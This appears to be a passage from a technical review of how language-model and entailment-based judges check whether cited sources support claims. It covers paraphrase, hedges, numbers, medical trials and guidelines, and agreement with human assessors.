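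GPT-4o did better when it chose each sentence in light of those already chosen (0.75 overall) than when it ranked all of them at once (0.69). The researchers then compared the resulting ranked list with a fixed selection of sentences. Five people with a computer-science background judged 100 claims. With the ranked list, they were right 94% of the time and read an average of 2.5 sentences, compared with 74% and 3.9 sentences for the fixed selection. In most of the failures with the fixed selection, the readers couldn't decide, which suggests that it had left out necessary evidence. The study is small, but the result favours letting an overseer keep reading down a ranked list of evidence.

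### Combined and individual verdicts

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* combines two of the methods. It splits each sentence into facts and, to measure recall, judges each fact against all its cited video or audio segments together. It then judges each segment individually to measure precision. A fact spread over two segments can still pass, which avoids the main weakness of taking the best source for each sub-claim.

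Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge tested, had an F1 of 73.1 on 917 human-labelled test examples, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had 72.9. The paper pools the combined and individual judgments, so their difficulty can't be compared from these figures. Over whole responses, the automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.59 for recall and 0.65 for precision. These correlations are higher than when a model scores the response directly, but too weak to rely on the score of a single response.

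Precision can be too low when several citations stand at the end of a sentence, because the method pairs each citation with every fact in the sentence. The trial sentence has two facts and two citations, so there are four pairs. Source 1 supports only the enrolment and source 2 only the fall in relapses, so precision is 2/4, although both citations are correct and necessary. Placing each citation directly after the fact it supports would raise the score to 1.

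The paper's evidence for the rule comes from 600 sentences. Of these, 89 had several citations, and 71 of the 89 had them grouped at the end. In all 71, annotators had assigned every citation to every fact. But the citations were short segments of one video, often the sound and picture of the same moment. Separate documents are more likely to cover separate facts, so for research reports it would be better to count a citation as precise if it supports at least one fact in the sentence.

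### Sentences that need two sources

Human studies provide little evidence of how well checkers handle sentences that no single source supports. At TREC 2024, the assessors judged only the first citation of each sentence, and RAGTIME, a TREC task on report writing, requires each source to suffice alone. The annotators for ALCE and for Liu and colleagues' audit judged sources together, but neither study reports agreement separately for such sentences.

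The audit's labels could fill part of this gap. Its workers judged the cited pages both individually and together, so a researcher could select the statements that the pages fully support together but that no single page fully supports. Running a current judge on those statements with all three methods would show how many statements each method wrongly rejects. Measuring wrong acceptances would require harder cases, such as pairs of sources on two different trials, or sources that report the same trial but disagree about its result.

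## Paraphrase, numbers, hedges and unstated knowledge

A checker can make mistakes even when it has one short source and the right claim, because of the claim's wording. The table lists the features of language that commonly cause this, with an invented example of each and the error it tends to produce.

| Feature | Source text | Claim | Supported? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Three in ten controls fell ill again | 30% of untreated patients relapsed | Yes | False rejection |
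| Shared wording | The treated patients did better than the controls | The controls did better than the treated patients | No | False acceptance |
| Negation | The drug failed to prevent relapses | The drug did not prevent relapses | Yes | False rejection |
| Quantifier | Some patients relapsed | Most patients relapsed | No | False acceptance |
| Number | Relapses fell to 20% | Relapses fell by 20% | No | False acceptance |
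| Arithmetic | 30% of controls and 20% of treated patients relapsed | Relapses were a third lower among treated patients | Yes | False rejection |
| Date | As of 2019, no drug was available | No drug is available | No | False acceptance |
| Earlier reference | The trial ran in Norway. It enrolled 200 patients | The Norwegian trial enrolled 200 patients | Yes | False rejection |
| Hedge | The drug may reduce relapses | The drug reduces relapses | No | False acceptance |
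| Cause | Patients who took the drug relapsed less often | The drug prevents relapses | No | False acceptance |
| Scope | The drug reduced relapses in children | The drug reduces relapses | No | False acceptance |
| Unstated knowledge | Alkalis raise the pH of pool water | Calcium carbonate raises the pH of pool water | Depends on the reader | False rejection |

The false rejections come from claims that reword the source or need a step it leaves to the reader, and the false acceptances come from claims that keep most of its words but change one detail. A checker that judged support partly by similar wording would make both mistakes. References to earlier text are a simpler problem, since they mostly cause trouble when the checker gets a single sentence without its neighbours, as in the Plankalkül case.

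### False claims in familiar words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether NLI models rely on shared words. They generated HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs of short sentences in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not.

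The four models they tested included BERT, a Google encoder that was among the best at the time. All four did well on the usual NLI test. On HANS, they labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, but in most cases they got under 10% of the non-entailed pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. BERT labelled every pair with the subject and object swapped as entailed. In a citation check, these errors on non-entailed pairs would mean accepting claims that the evidence doesn't support.

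Much of this failure comes from the training data. In MNLI, the dataset all four models were trained on, 2,158 examples fitted the rule that shared words mean entailment and only 261 broke it, so models were rarely penalized for following the rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, most of the models did very well on HANS.

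Adding training examples could also overcorrect the model. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, so the training had replaced false acceptances with false rejections. Crowd workers also found these sentences hard, labelling 76% correctly compared with 97% for linguists, but they made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs as on the others.

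None of the recent studies of citation judges described so far reruns HANS. The closest evidence is Leung and colleagues' test, in which the planted errors included reversed causes and the judges caught most of even the subtlest kinds of error. A modern judge would therefore probably detect a swap of who paid whom in a short sentence. It is less clear whether it would detect the same swap in a page of text about actors and judges, and there is less reason to trust the small entailment models still in use.

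### What experts accept and AutoAIS rejects

The opposite error, rejecting good citations, shows up most clearly when readers know the subject well. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 people with formal training and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields, from music to medicine. These experts wrote 2,177 questions from their own fields. Six systems, Bing Chat and five based on GPT-4, answered with citations, and the experts then reviewed the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence.

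For each claim, experts judged whether the evidence supported it completely, whether it was correct, whether it needed a citation, and whether the source was reliable. About 35% of medical claims and about 31% of legal claims had incomplete support. About 51% of medical claims cited sources that the experts did not rate as fully reliable. Only one expert judged each claim, so there is no measure of agreement between experts. The researchers checked the labels for 120 questions in medicine and engineering, fields they knew, and agreed with most types of label more than 85% of the time.

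They then ran AutoAIS, with the entailment model from *TRUE*, on the same claims. When a source exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens, they gave the model only the two sentences with the highest entailment scores. The table compares the model's verdicts with the experts', before and after further training on some of the experts' labels. Precision and recall are for the class "supported".

| System that wrote the answer | Precision | Recall | Precision, fine-tuned | Recall, fine-tuned |
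|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, citing from memory | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Searches a web archive, then answers | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Searches Google, then answers | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Answers, then searches a web archive | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Answers, then searches Google | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

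When AutoAIS passed a claim, experts usually agreed that the source supported it. But it also flagged 62% of the claims that experts found fully supported, so someone who checked every flagged source would have spent much of their time confirming good citations.

The two Google systems provide indirect evidence that faithful paraphrase causes false rejections. Both used Google results that the researchers had split into passages in the same way, but recall was 0.74 when the system read the passages before answering and 0.17 when it found them afterwards. A model that writes from a passage tends to borrow more of its wording than one that finds the passage after writing. Another possible explanation is that the experts were more generous towards citations added afterwards, and the published figures can't separate the two. None of the judge studies described so far tests paraphrase by itself.

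Malaviya and colleagues identify unstated knowledge as a typical cause of disagreement between AutoAIS and experts. One answer advised adding baking soda or calcium carbonate to acidic water to raise its pH. The source explained that alkalis raise the pH of pool water and named two of them, but not calcium carbonate. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the citation, but AutoAIS scored it 0. Another common cause was that AutoAIS scored claims drawing on several sources as unsupported.

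### Strict checkers or generous readers

One view of this gap is that the checker is too strict. No source states everything its readers already know, and a page on pool chemistry doesn't need to list every alkali. Korman and colleagues therefore defined entailment relative to a group of readers, and here those readers were the experts who had asked the questions. Fine-tuning also closed most of the gap, which suggests that the experts' standard was at least consistent enough for a model to learn. Some rejections were unrelated to background knowledge, because the model saw only two sentences of a long source.

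The other view is that the experts were too generous. Under AIS, a source must support the claim by itself, and an expert who knows that a claim is true may not notice that the source leaves part of it out. The experts also spent only about 14 minutes on each answer, which had about six claims. That left less than two and a half minutes per claim, including the time they took to judge its accuracy and relevance and correct the text.

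Fine-tuning trained the model to match the experts' verdicts, so it was an improvement only if those verdicts were right. If the experts were too lenient, the model learned to be too lenient as well. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how its errors changed. Of about 12,600 claims, 5,946 needed a citation and had full support, and the experts thought about a fifth needed no citation, so perhaps 60% to 65% of the cited claims were fully supported. With that mix, fine-tuning cut the false rejection rate from 62% to 9% but raised the false acceptance rate from under 10% to somewhere between 30% and 37%.

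Recent systems are often strict. In their study of clinical quotations, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to use no outside knowledge and to treat the user's question as context, not evidence. If the judge could not decide between two verdicts, it had to choose the one less favorable to the claim. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a similarly strict check on a program that writes fact-checking articles. Adding "in a review by" and the reviewer's name to a cited sentence lowered the citation scores by 0.037, because the linked page did not name the reviewer. The judge, a Llama model, also rejected added dates and verdict labels.

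Sometimes a claim is correct even though the evidence cited for it is insufficient. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined reasoning problems in which people had cited the premises behind each claim. In 230 cases, the claim did not follow from the cited premises, but in 191 of these (83%) it did follow from the problem's full set of premises. People had usually left out a premise they were relying on. The other 39 claims did not follow even from the full set.

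The pool claim fits this description, since a second citation to a page that calls calcium carbonate an alkali would satisfy both the expert and a strict checker. A sensible compromise is for the judge to list any fact it would need to add before accepting a claim. An overseer can then approve "calcium carbonate is an alkali" in seconds and take longer over less familiar facts. None of the studies above tests this approach, and a judge might rely on an assumption it fails to list.

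### Negation, numbers and dates

Larger recent judges mostly handle simple negation correctly. McCoy and colleagues describe how older NLI models tended to label a pair as a contradiction whenever "not" appeared, because that pattern was common in their training data. Such a model could reject "The drug did not prevent relapses" even when the source reported that the drug had failed. The judges in Leung and colleagues' test caught nearly all plain negations, but the test measured only whether judges flag a false negation. It did not cover true claims that contain "not", or whether judges can tell "not all patients relapsed" from "no patients relapsed".

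Judges have probably improved on plain numbers since GPT-4 accepted the wrong average salary, though the same test found that they still miss some subtle edits, such as understated figures. Such tests compare one number with another, but some claims require arithmetic. If a source reports a fall from 30% to 20%, the correct claim "a third lower" repeats neither number, while the false claim "fell by 20%" repeats one of them. None of the benchmarks described so far reports arithmetic separately for recent judges. Both GPT-3.5 and the people analysing its errors misjudged the one worked case, the claim about Ireland's last World Cup.

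*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested dates more thoroughly, using 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced. Each question asked which document specified something as of a given date, and the answer cited the old standard. That answer is right for a date before the replacement and wrong for a date after it, so a judge has to compare dates to get both versions right. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no statement that one had replaced the other.

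GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B caught 31. When the question gave the earlier date, Claude wrongly objected to three of the citations, and the other judges objected to none. In a pilot, an older open model with 32 billion parameters objected to almost every old citation, whatever the date.

The judges still relied on resemblance to decide whether one standard had replaced another. Where the two titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 replacements and Claude caught 7. The judges also wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 older standards as replaced when a newer one had only amended them, and in every such case the two titles were nearly identical. Some of these false alarms were defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the same protocol. A checker that receives only the cited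 standard cannot detect that a newer one exists.

### Hedges, causes and scope

Current judges have the most trouble with claims that go slightly beyond their source. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific sentences. Some edits made a sentence stronger than its evidence allowed, for example by dropping "may". Others, such as reordering clauses, left the claim unchanged. Three people independently confirmed which edits changed the claim, and the test included 246 edits that strengthened the claim and 96 that left it unchanged.

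Seven judges graded how well each sentence kept to its evidence. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts by choosing a cut-off for each judge that left at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after a harmless edit. On average, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, but only 31.9% changed after edits that should have changed them.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
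| Claim extended to a neighbouring subject | 44.5% |
| Conditions dropped | 37.9% |
| One observation stated as a general rule | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge dropped | 21.0% |
| Harmless changes of format, style or order | 2.9% to 8.4% |

Chen and colleagues group the edits into those that widen a claim's scope and those that strengthen its commitment. Judges noticed 38% of the scope edits and 26% of the strength edits, and all seven did better on scope, though one by only 0.3 points. However, judges noticed dropped conditions, a strength edit, more often than they noticed two of the four scope edits, and the researchers report that a different grouping explains the results somewhat better. The figures for each type of edit are more useful, since a judge that misses four out of five dropped hedges is a poor check on a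 report that turns "may" into "does".

Most of the judges were small, so the results do not carry over directly to the largest models. The share of edits noticed ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 90% requirement favours strict cut-offs, which leave some real changes undetected, and one judge's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs. A judge that found both versions overstated would also count as missing the change, so an unchanged verdict is not always a false acceptance. According to the abstract, scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the results section lists that experiment as not yet done.

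*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on similar questions. Its benchmark, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims, with both claims in a pair about the same passage. The passage supports one claim, and the other goes further than the passage in one respect. In one pair, the source reports that men may have been more susceptible to a plague, and the stronger claim is that they were. In another, the source estimates that each Ebola patient infected 1.5 to 2.0 people, and the stronger claim gives 2.0. In other pairs, the stronger claim turns an association into a cause, or a trial in children into a finding about all patients. Two annotators judged each candidate pair independently (kappa 0.78) before a joint review.

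The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. With an ordinary prompt about support, they failed to score the stronger claim lower in 47.2% of cases. When the prompt asked whether the evidence warranted a claim of that strength, they failed in 24.5% of cases, whether or not it also listed the kinds of overstatement to look for. With irrelevant criteria in the prompt, they failed in 50.9%. Overseers can therefore get much of the gain by asking about strength. With the ordinary prompt, the judges handled causal wording best and had more trouble with numbers, dates and hedges.

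These percentages count a tie as a failure even if the judge rejected both claims, so they are not false acceptance rates. With the second prompt, each claim could only pass or fail, and the published averages imply that the two claims got the same result in all but about one of the 194 failures. The averages don't show how often that result was a pass. Counting ties also explains why a crude measure of word overlap, whose scores are finer and rarely tie, failed less often (32.8%) than the judges did with the ordinary prompt. The pairs were chosen to show clear overstatements, so none of the figures estimates how common the problem is in real reports.

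The ordinary prompt used three grades, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The judges scored the stronger claim lower in 418 of 792 comparisons, but the average gap over all comparisons was only 0.333. In most of the 418, the stronger claim therefore probably lost just half a point, often by dropping from full to partial support. That drop may not show in the final score. *InsightRAG* instructs the judge to label overstated claims "partially supported" but counts partial support as support, so a survey that turned every "may" into "does" could keep a perfect score even if the judge caught every change.

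## Checking scientific and medical claims

Claims that go slightly beyond their source are a particular problem in medicine, because a clinical result holds only for the population, treatment, dose, comparison and outcome that researchers tested. A claim about the result has to match the source on all of these. Suppose source 2 reports that 20% of adults who took 10 mg of the drug a day relapsed within a year, against 30% of those on placebo. It supports the claim that 10 mg a day cut relapses in adults by a third compared with placebo. It doesn't support the same claim about children, a 5 mg dose, a comparison with an older drug or hospital admissions, although most of the words in those claims appear in the source. In Chen and colleagues' test, judges mostly kept their verdict when a claim was widened to cover a broader population.

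The evidence for scientific and medical claims is often hard for an automated checker to obtain and read. Trial results often appear in tables, and converting the page to plain text may separate the numbers from the row and column headings needed to interpret them. Academic publishers often block automated requests, so a checker may have only the abstract. An abstract can state the main result more strongly than the paper's results section does, and it may leave out doses and subgroups. A checker that reads only the abstract can therefore pass an overstated claim or flag a correct one whose evidence appears only later in the paper.

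Clinical guidelines also grade how strongly they recommend something. If a guideline says that a drug "is reasonable" for a group of patients, it doesn't support the claim that the drug "is recommended" for them, even if the drug, dose and patients all match.

*MedCite* (2025), a system that adds citations to medical answers, uses a judge prompt with no rules on population, dose or strength. The prompt tells the judge to act as a helpful medical expert and decide whether the document supports the statement fully, partly or not at all. According to the paper's abstract, the automatic results still correlate well with experts' annotations.

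A checker can correctly find that a source supports a claim even when the source doesn't suit the reader. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats suitability as a separate question that depends on the source's study design, date, population and institutional authority. For example, a 1995 trial may fully support a claim about a drug that doctors no longer use.

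### An entailment model on SciFact and CliniFact

A checker can do well on one set of scientific claims and fail on another. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) compared a small entailment model based on DeBERTa-v3 with three open language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B). They tested the models on 448 claims from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and 1,587 from CliniFact, which pairs claims from clinical research with publications. A program picked the five sentences in each source that best matched the claim, and each model judged from those five whether the source supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little evidence.

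On SciFact, the entailment model had an accuracy of 0.743, within the language models' range of 0.70 to 0.78. On CliniFact, its accuracy fell to 0.270, while the language models reached 0.79 to 0.84. A program that always answered "not enough evidence" would have scored 0.65 on CliniFact.

Much of the collapse comes from the way the researchers combined the five sentences. The entailment model gave each sentence i a probability of entailment (Eᵢ), of contradiction (Cᵢ) and of neutral. The researchers weighted these by the sentence's relevance Rᵢ and calculated

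support score = Σ RᵢEᵢ / (Σ RᵢEᵢ + Σ RᵢCᵢ)

A claim counted as supported if its score was at least 0.52 and as contradicted if it was 0.48 or lower. The researchers left the neutral probability out of the formula so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one decisive sentence. But this meant a claim could get "not enough evidence" only if its score fell between 0.48 and 0.52, even if all five sentences were irrelevant.

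For one CliniFact claim, the neutral label had 97% of the weighted probability. The remaining 3% was split 55 to 45 in favour of entailment, so the program returned "support" on an entailment probability of less than 2%. The correct answer was "not enough evidence", which all three language models returned. The rule made this kind of error on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, labelling 447 supported and 531 contradicted.

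The researchers had chosen the rule and its threshold on 166 other SciFact claims, all of which the source either supported or contradicted, so a checker could never gain by answering "not enough evidence". An alternative rule, which required a single sentence to reach the threshold, did worse on those claims (an F1 of 0.645 against 0.724), but it would probably have rejected many of the CliniFact claims that the chosen rule accepted. The SciFact claims in the main test also all had a definite answer. The near parity on SciFact therefore overstates how well the entailment model compares with the language models, since it was not penalized for being unable to abstain, while a language model lost a point whenever it was too cautious.

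The rule may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. In 61.5% of the 978 errors, or about 600 claims, neutral made up more than 90% of the weighted probability. If the program had answered "not enough evidence" for those claims without losing any correct verdicts elsewhere, its accuracy on CliniFact would have risen to about 0.65, no better than always giving that answer. A lower cut-off for neutral would have corrected more errors, but it might also have rejected more supported claims. The study can't separate a weakness on clinical language from a weakness on claims without evidence, because all the claims without evidence came from CliniFact. It also left out 383 claims that CliniFact labels "inconclusive", which may be among the hardest to judge.

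The language models Qwen3 and Mistral had similar overall accuracy (0.81 and 0.77) but made different errors. Across both datasets, Qwen3 passed 3% of the unsupported claims, and Mistral passed 20%. However, Qwen3 failed to pass 37% of the supported claims, compared with 18% for Mistral.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues expected to reduce errors by requiring the entailment model and a language model to agree, and answering "not enough evidence" when they didn't. With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. A second checker helps only if it has some skill on the material, and the entailment model had very little on most of it.

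### SourceCheckup and its physicians

SourceCheckup automatically audits the sources that chatbots give for medical answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, took 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered the questions and listed links to their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source listed for that answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it.

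The researchers checked each statement against every source in the list because they often couldn't tell which source went with which statement. This favors the models, since a statement with the wrong footnote passes if another source in the list supports it.

Three physicians assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources to validate GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the physicians agreed with one another on average. The paper describes their task both as deciding whether the source supported the statement and as scoring whether GPT-4's decision was correct. If the physicians saw GPT-4's decision first, the agreement is probably too high. The pairs came only from questions based on the Mayo Clinic and Reddit pages, so they didn't test the judge on questions drawn from text written for doctors.

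About 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that none of the sources supported. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. The unsupported statements were concentrated in some answers. Answers in the physicians' sample had about 4.6 statements each. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about a fifth of answers that long would be fully supported, but more than half were. An overseer who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to check the rest of that answer first.

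Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, repeated the audit with seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Again, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported. All of these models are now out of date.

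### Verbatim quotations from guidelines

A system can make its claims easier to check by quoting the passage that supports each one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well 14 models do this. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Some questions asked for a threshold, some described a patient, and some asked how to explain a treatment choice. For each question, every model received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim.

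In the evaluation, a language model first picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim. A program then checked whether a citation covered each claim and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. Finally, a judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. The table covers eight of the models and shows what share of each model's total claims passed. Its last two columns come from two further experiments.

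| Model | Accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports claim | After fresh search for quotations | Prompt asking for complete quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
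| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 8.3% |

The weakest models failed because they left out quotations or misquoted. Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotations covered too little of what it claimed. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

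Across all 14 models, the judge found 3,145 claims with an accurate quotation that didn't fully support them. Of these, 87% added a detail that wasn't in the quotation, 9% overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must", and 4% covered a broader population than the quotation did. This breakdown is less certain than the total. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, counted 196 overstated recommendations to the first judge's 293, and 166 broadened populations to its 115. Since judges often miss when a claim drops a hedge, both may have undercounted the overstated recommendations.

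Opus 5 wrote long sentences, which are harder to support in full, but length explains little of its low score. If it had written the same mix of short and long sentences as GPT-5.4, about 45% of its claims with quotations would have been fully supported, rather than 38%. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 77%.

The wording of the prompt explains more of the low score. The researchers first asked for a "short" quotation. When they asked instead for one that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. The 37.1% was also the lowest of three runs, and the other two gave about 43%.

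For the fresh search, DeepSeek V4 Flash looked for the missing detail in the guideline sections the model had read. It returned a passage for 316 of the 345 claims by Opus 5 that needed one, which raised the share from 37.1% to 85.1%. This suggests that Opus 5 usually took its details from the guideline but didn't quote enough of it. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because a program confirmed that each new passage appeared in the guideline, but no separate judge checked that it supported the claim. The search also returned a passage at least 87% of the time for every model. Running it on claims with planted errors would show how often it returns a passage that doesn't support the claim.

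Two of the paper's authors validated the main judge by labelling 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. The sample was chosen to include 30 claims the judge had called fully supported, 30 it had called partly supported and 10 it had called neither. Cohen's kappa was 0.858 and 0.810 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.853 between the two annotators. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of the judge's "full" verdicts, but with a sample that small, up to about one in ten such verdicts could still be wrong.

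When the judge erred, it was usually too strict. Of the 30 claims that it called partly supported, one annotator thought 4 had full support and the other thought 5 did. If the judge made similar errors on Opus 5's claims, the model's true score would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. The scores also depended on which judge was used. Grok 4.3 rated 29.6% of Opus 5's quoted claims as fully supported, while DeepSeek rated 37.8% that way. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 64.1% and 76.9%. All three judges put GPT-5.4 far ahead of Opus 5, so that comparison is much more reliable than either model's exact score.

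The word-for-word check can also miss errors in quotations from a guideline's tables and figures. GPT-4o transcribed these into text, and the program compared quotations with the transcription. If GPT-4o misread a dose, a model could quote the wrong dose and pass.

### Judges that see no sources

Some evaluations ask a judge to rate how verifiable an answer is without giving it the sources. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases that doctors easily confuse. GPT-4.1 answered each scenario in three ways: from memory, from source texts without identifiers, and from a knowledge graph whose links each carry the number of a record in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Three language models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) then rated all 108 answers for verifiability from 1 to 5.

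In a second round, the judges also received an audit showing which PubMed IDs existed, what the papers were called and whether they concerned the right diseases.

| How GPT-4.1 answered | Judges saw only the answer | Judges also saw the audit |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| From source texts without identifiers | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| From the knowledge graph | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the audit, the judges gave high marks to answers that cited almost nothing. Working from memory, GPT-4.1 had produced only two PubMed IDs across all 36 scenarios, both for papers in unrelated fields. The judges seem to have rated how well referenced a text sounded, and they agreed with each other slightly less than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.09).

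With the audit, alpha rose to 0.89, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all three judges read the same report, which nearly gave them the answer. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a second language model can't verify the first one's citations. That is too broad, because these judges couldn't open the sources, which a support checker can do. The result does rule out asking a model to rate an answer's referencing from the answer alone.

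Three neurologists also rated some of the answers without knowing which system had written them. They rated the knowledge graph 0.67 to 1.65 points higher on verifiability, a much smaller gap than the roughly three points in the judges' audited ratings. The correlation between the audited judges' ratings and the clinicians' was 0.73 for cases that the two senior neurologists had scored, but 0.25 for a larger set that included a trainee's scores. On that larger set, the correlation was slightly higher without the audit (0.30). The trainee had marked answers down for citing facts that a specialist knows by heart, so what counts as well referenced depends partly on the reader.

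The paper also reports 99% agreement between claims and their sources, in a check of 200 claims from the knowledge-graph answers. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the abstract of the paper it cited. It found that the abstract entailed 53% of the claims, contradicted 1% and was neutral on 46%. In one of the two contradictions, the claim gave a figure of 6% for patients with a certain antibody, while the cited paper reported 4.2%. The 99% is the share of claims that the abstract did not contradict, which is a much weaker standard than support. Some of the neutral claims may have support in the full papers, so the true rate of support is probably between 53% and 99%. Both the 99% figure and the CliniFact collapse come from a formula that gives the neutral category no weight.

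### Testing a checker in a new field

A checker's agreement with clinicians on one kind of medical text does not reliably predict its agreement on another. Ahmed and colleagues cite 92.7% agreement for VeriFact, which checks statements against patients' health records. The evidence in that task concerns one known patient, so a checker rarely has to determine whether a result from one population applies to another. A checker working with trials and guidelines has to do this constantly.

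A test set for a new field should include claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, especially when the source is on the same subject. Developers also need such claims when they choose the threshold and the rule for combining sentences. The CliniFact result shows that a rule can score best on claims that the source settles and then fail on claims that it leaves open.

The test should also include altered claims. A clinician can take a claim that the source supports and change only the population, dose, comparison, outcome or strength of the recommendation. The checker should pass the original and flag the altered version. If it flags all 100 altered doses in a test, its false acceptance rate for changes like those is probably below 3%. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, so some test claims should come from the system that the checker will oversee.

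The people who label the claims should have a similar medical background to the report's readers, because a neurologist may accept a source that leaves out a step a general practitioner would need to see cited.

Someone also has to compare the text the checker receives with the original page, starting with the tables. If a program has dropped the column headings, even a more accurate checker won't be able to tell which group a figure such as 20% belongs to. When only the abstract is available, "the abstract doesn't support this" is a more accurate verdict than "unsupported", and the overseer then knows to look for the full paper.

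## Measuring agreement with human judges

How often a checker agrees with people depends partly on how researchers collect the human verdicts. The TREC 2024 support study collected them in two ways, and agreement differed a lot between the two.

The 45 submissions answered questions from Bing's search logs using passages from a web collection. Thakur and colleagues had assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, grade how well each sentence's first citation supported it. GPT-4o graded the same sentence-passage pairs one at a time, returning only a label. A sentence that needed two sources could therefore be graded as partially supported at best.

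On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

| Topics and judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 topics: assessors, from scratch | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| 22 topics: GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |
| 14 topics: assessors, shown GPT-4o's label | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 |
| 14 topics: GPT-4o | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 |

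The 56% agreement on the from-scratch topics compares with 34% that the label counts would produce by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. The counts and the published percentages also determine the rest of the comparison:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

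GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessors in 31% of pairs and a lower one in 13%. If only full support counts as a pass, it passed about a quarter of the citations that the assessors rejected and flagged about a quarter of those they accepted.

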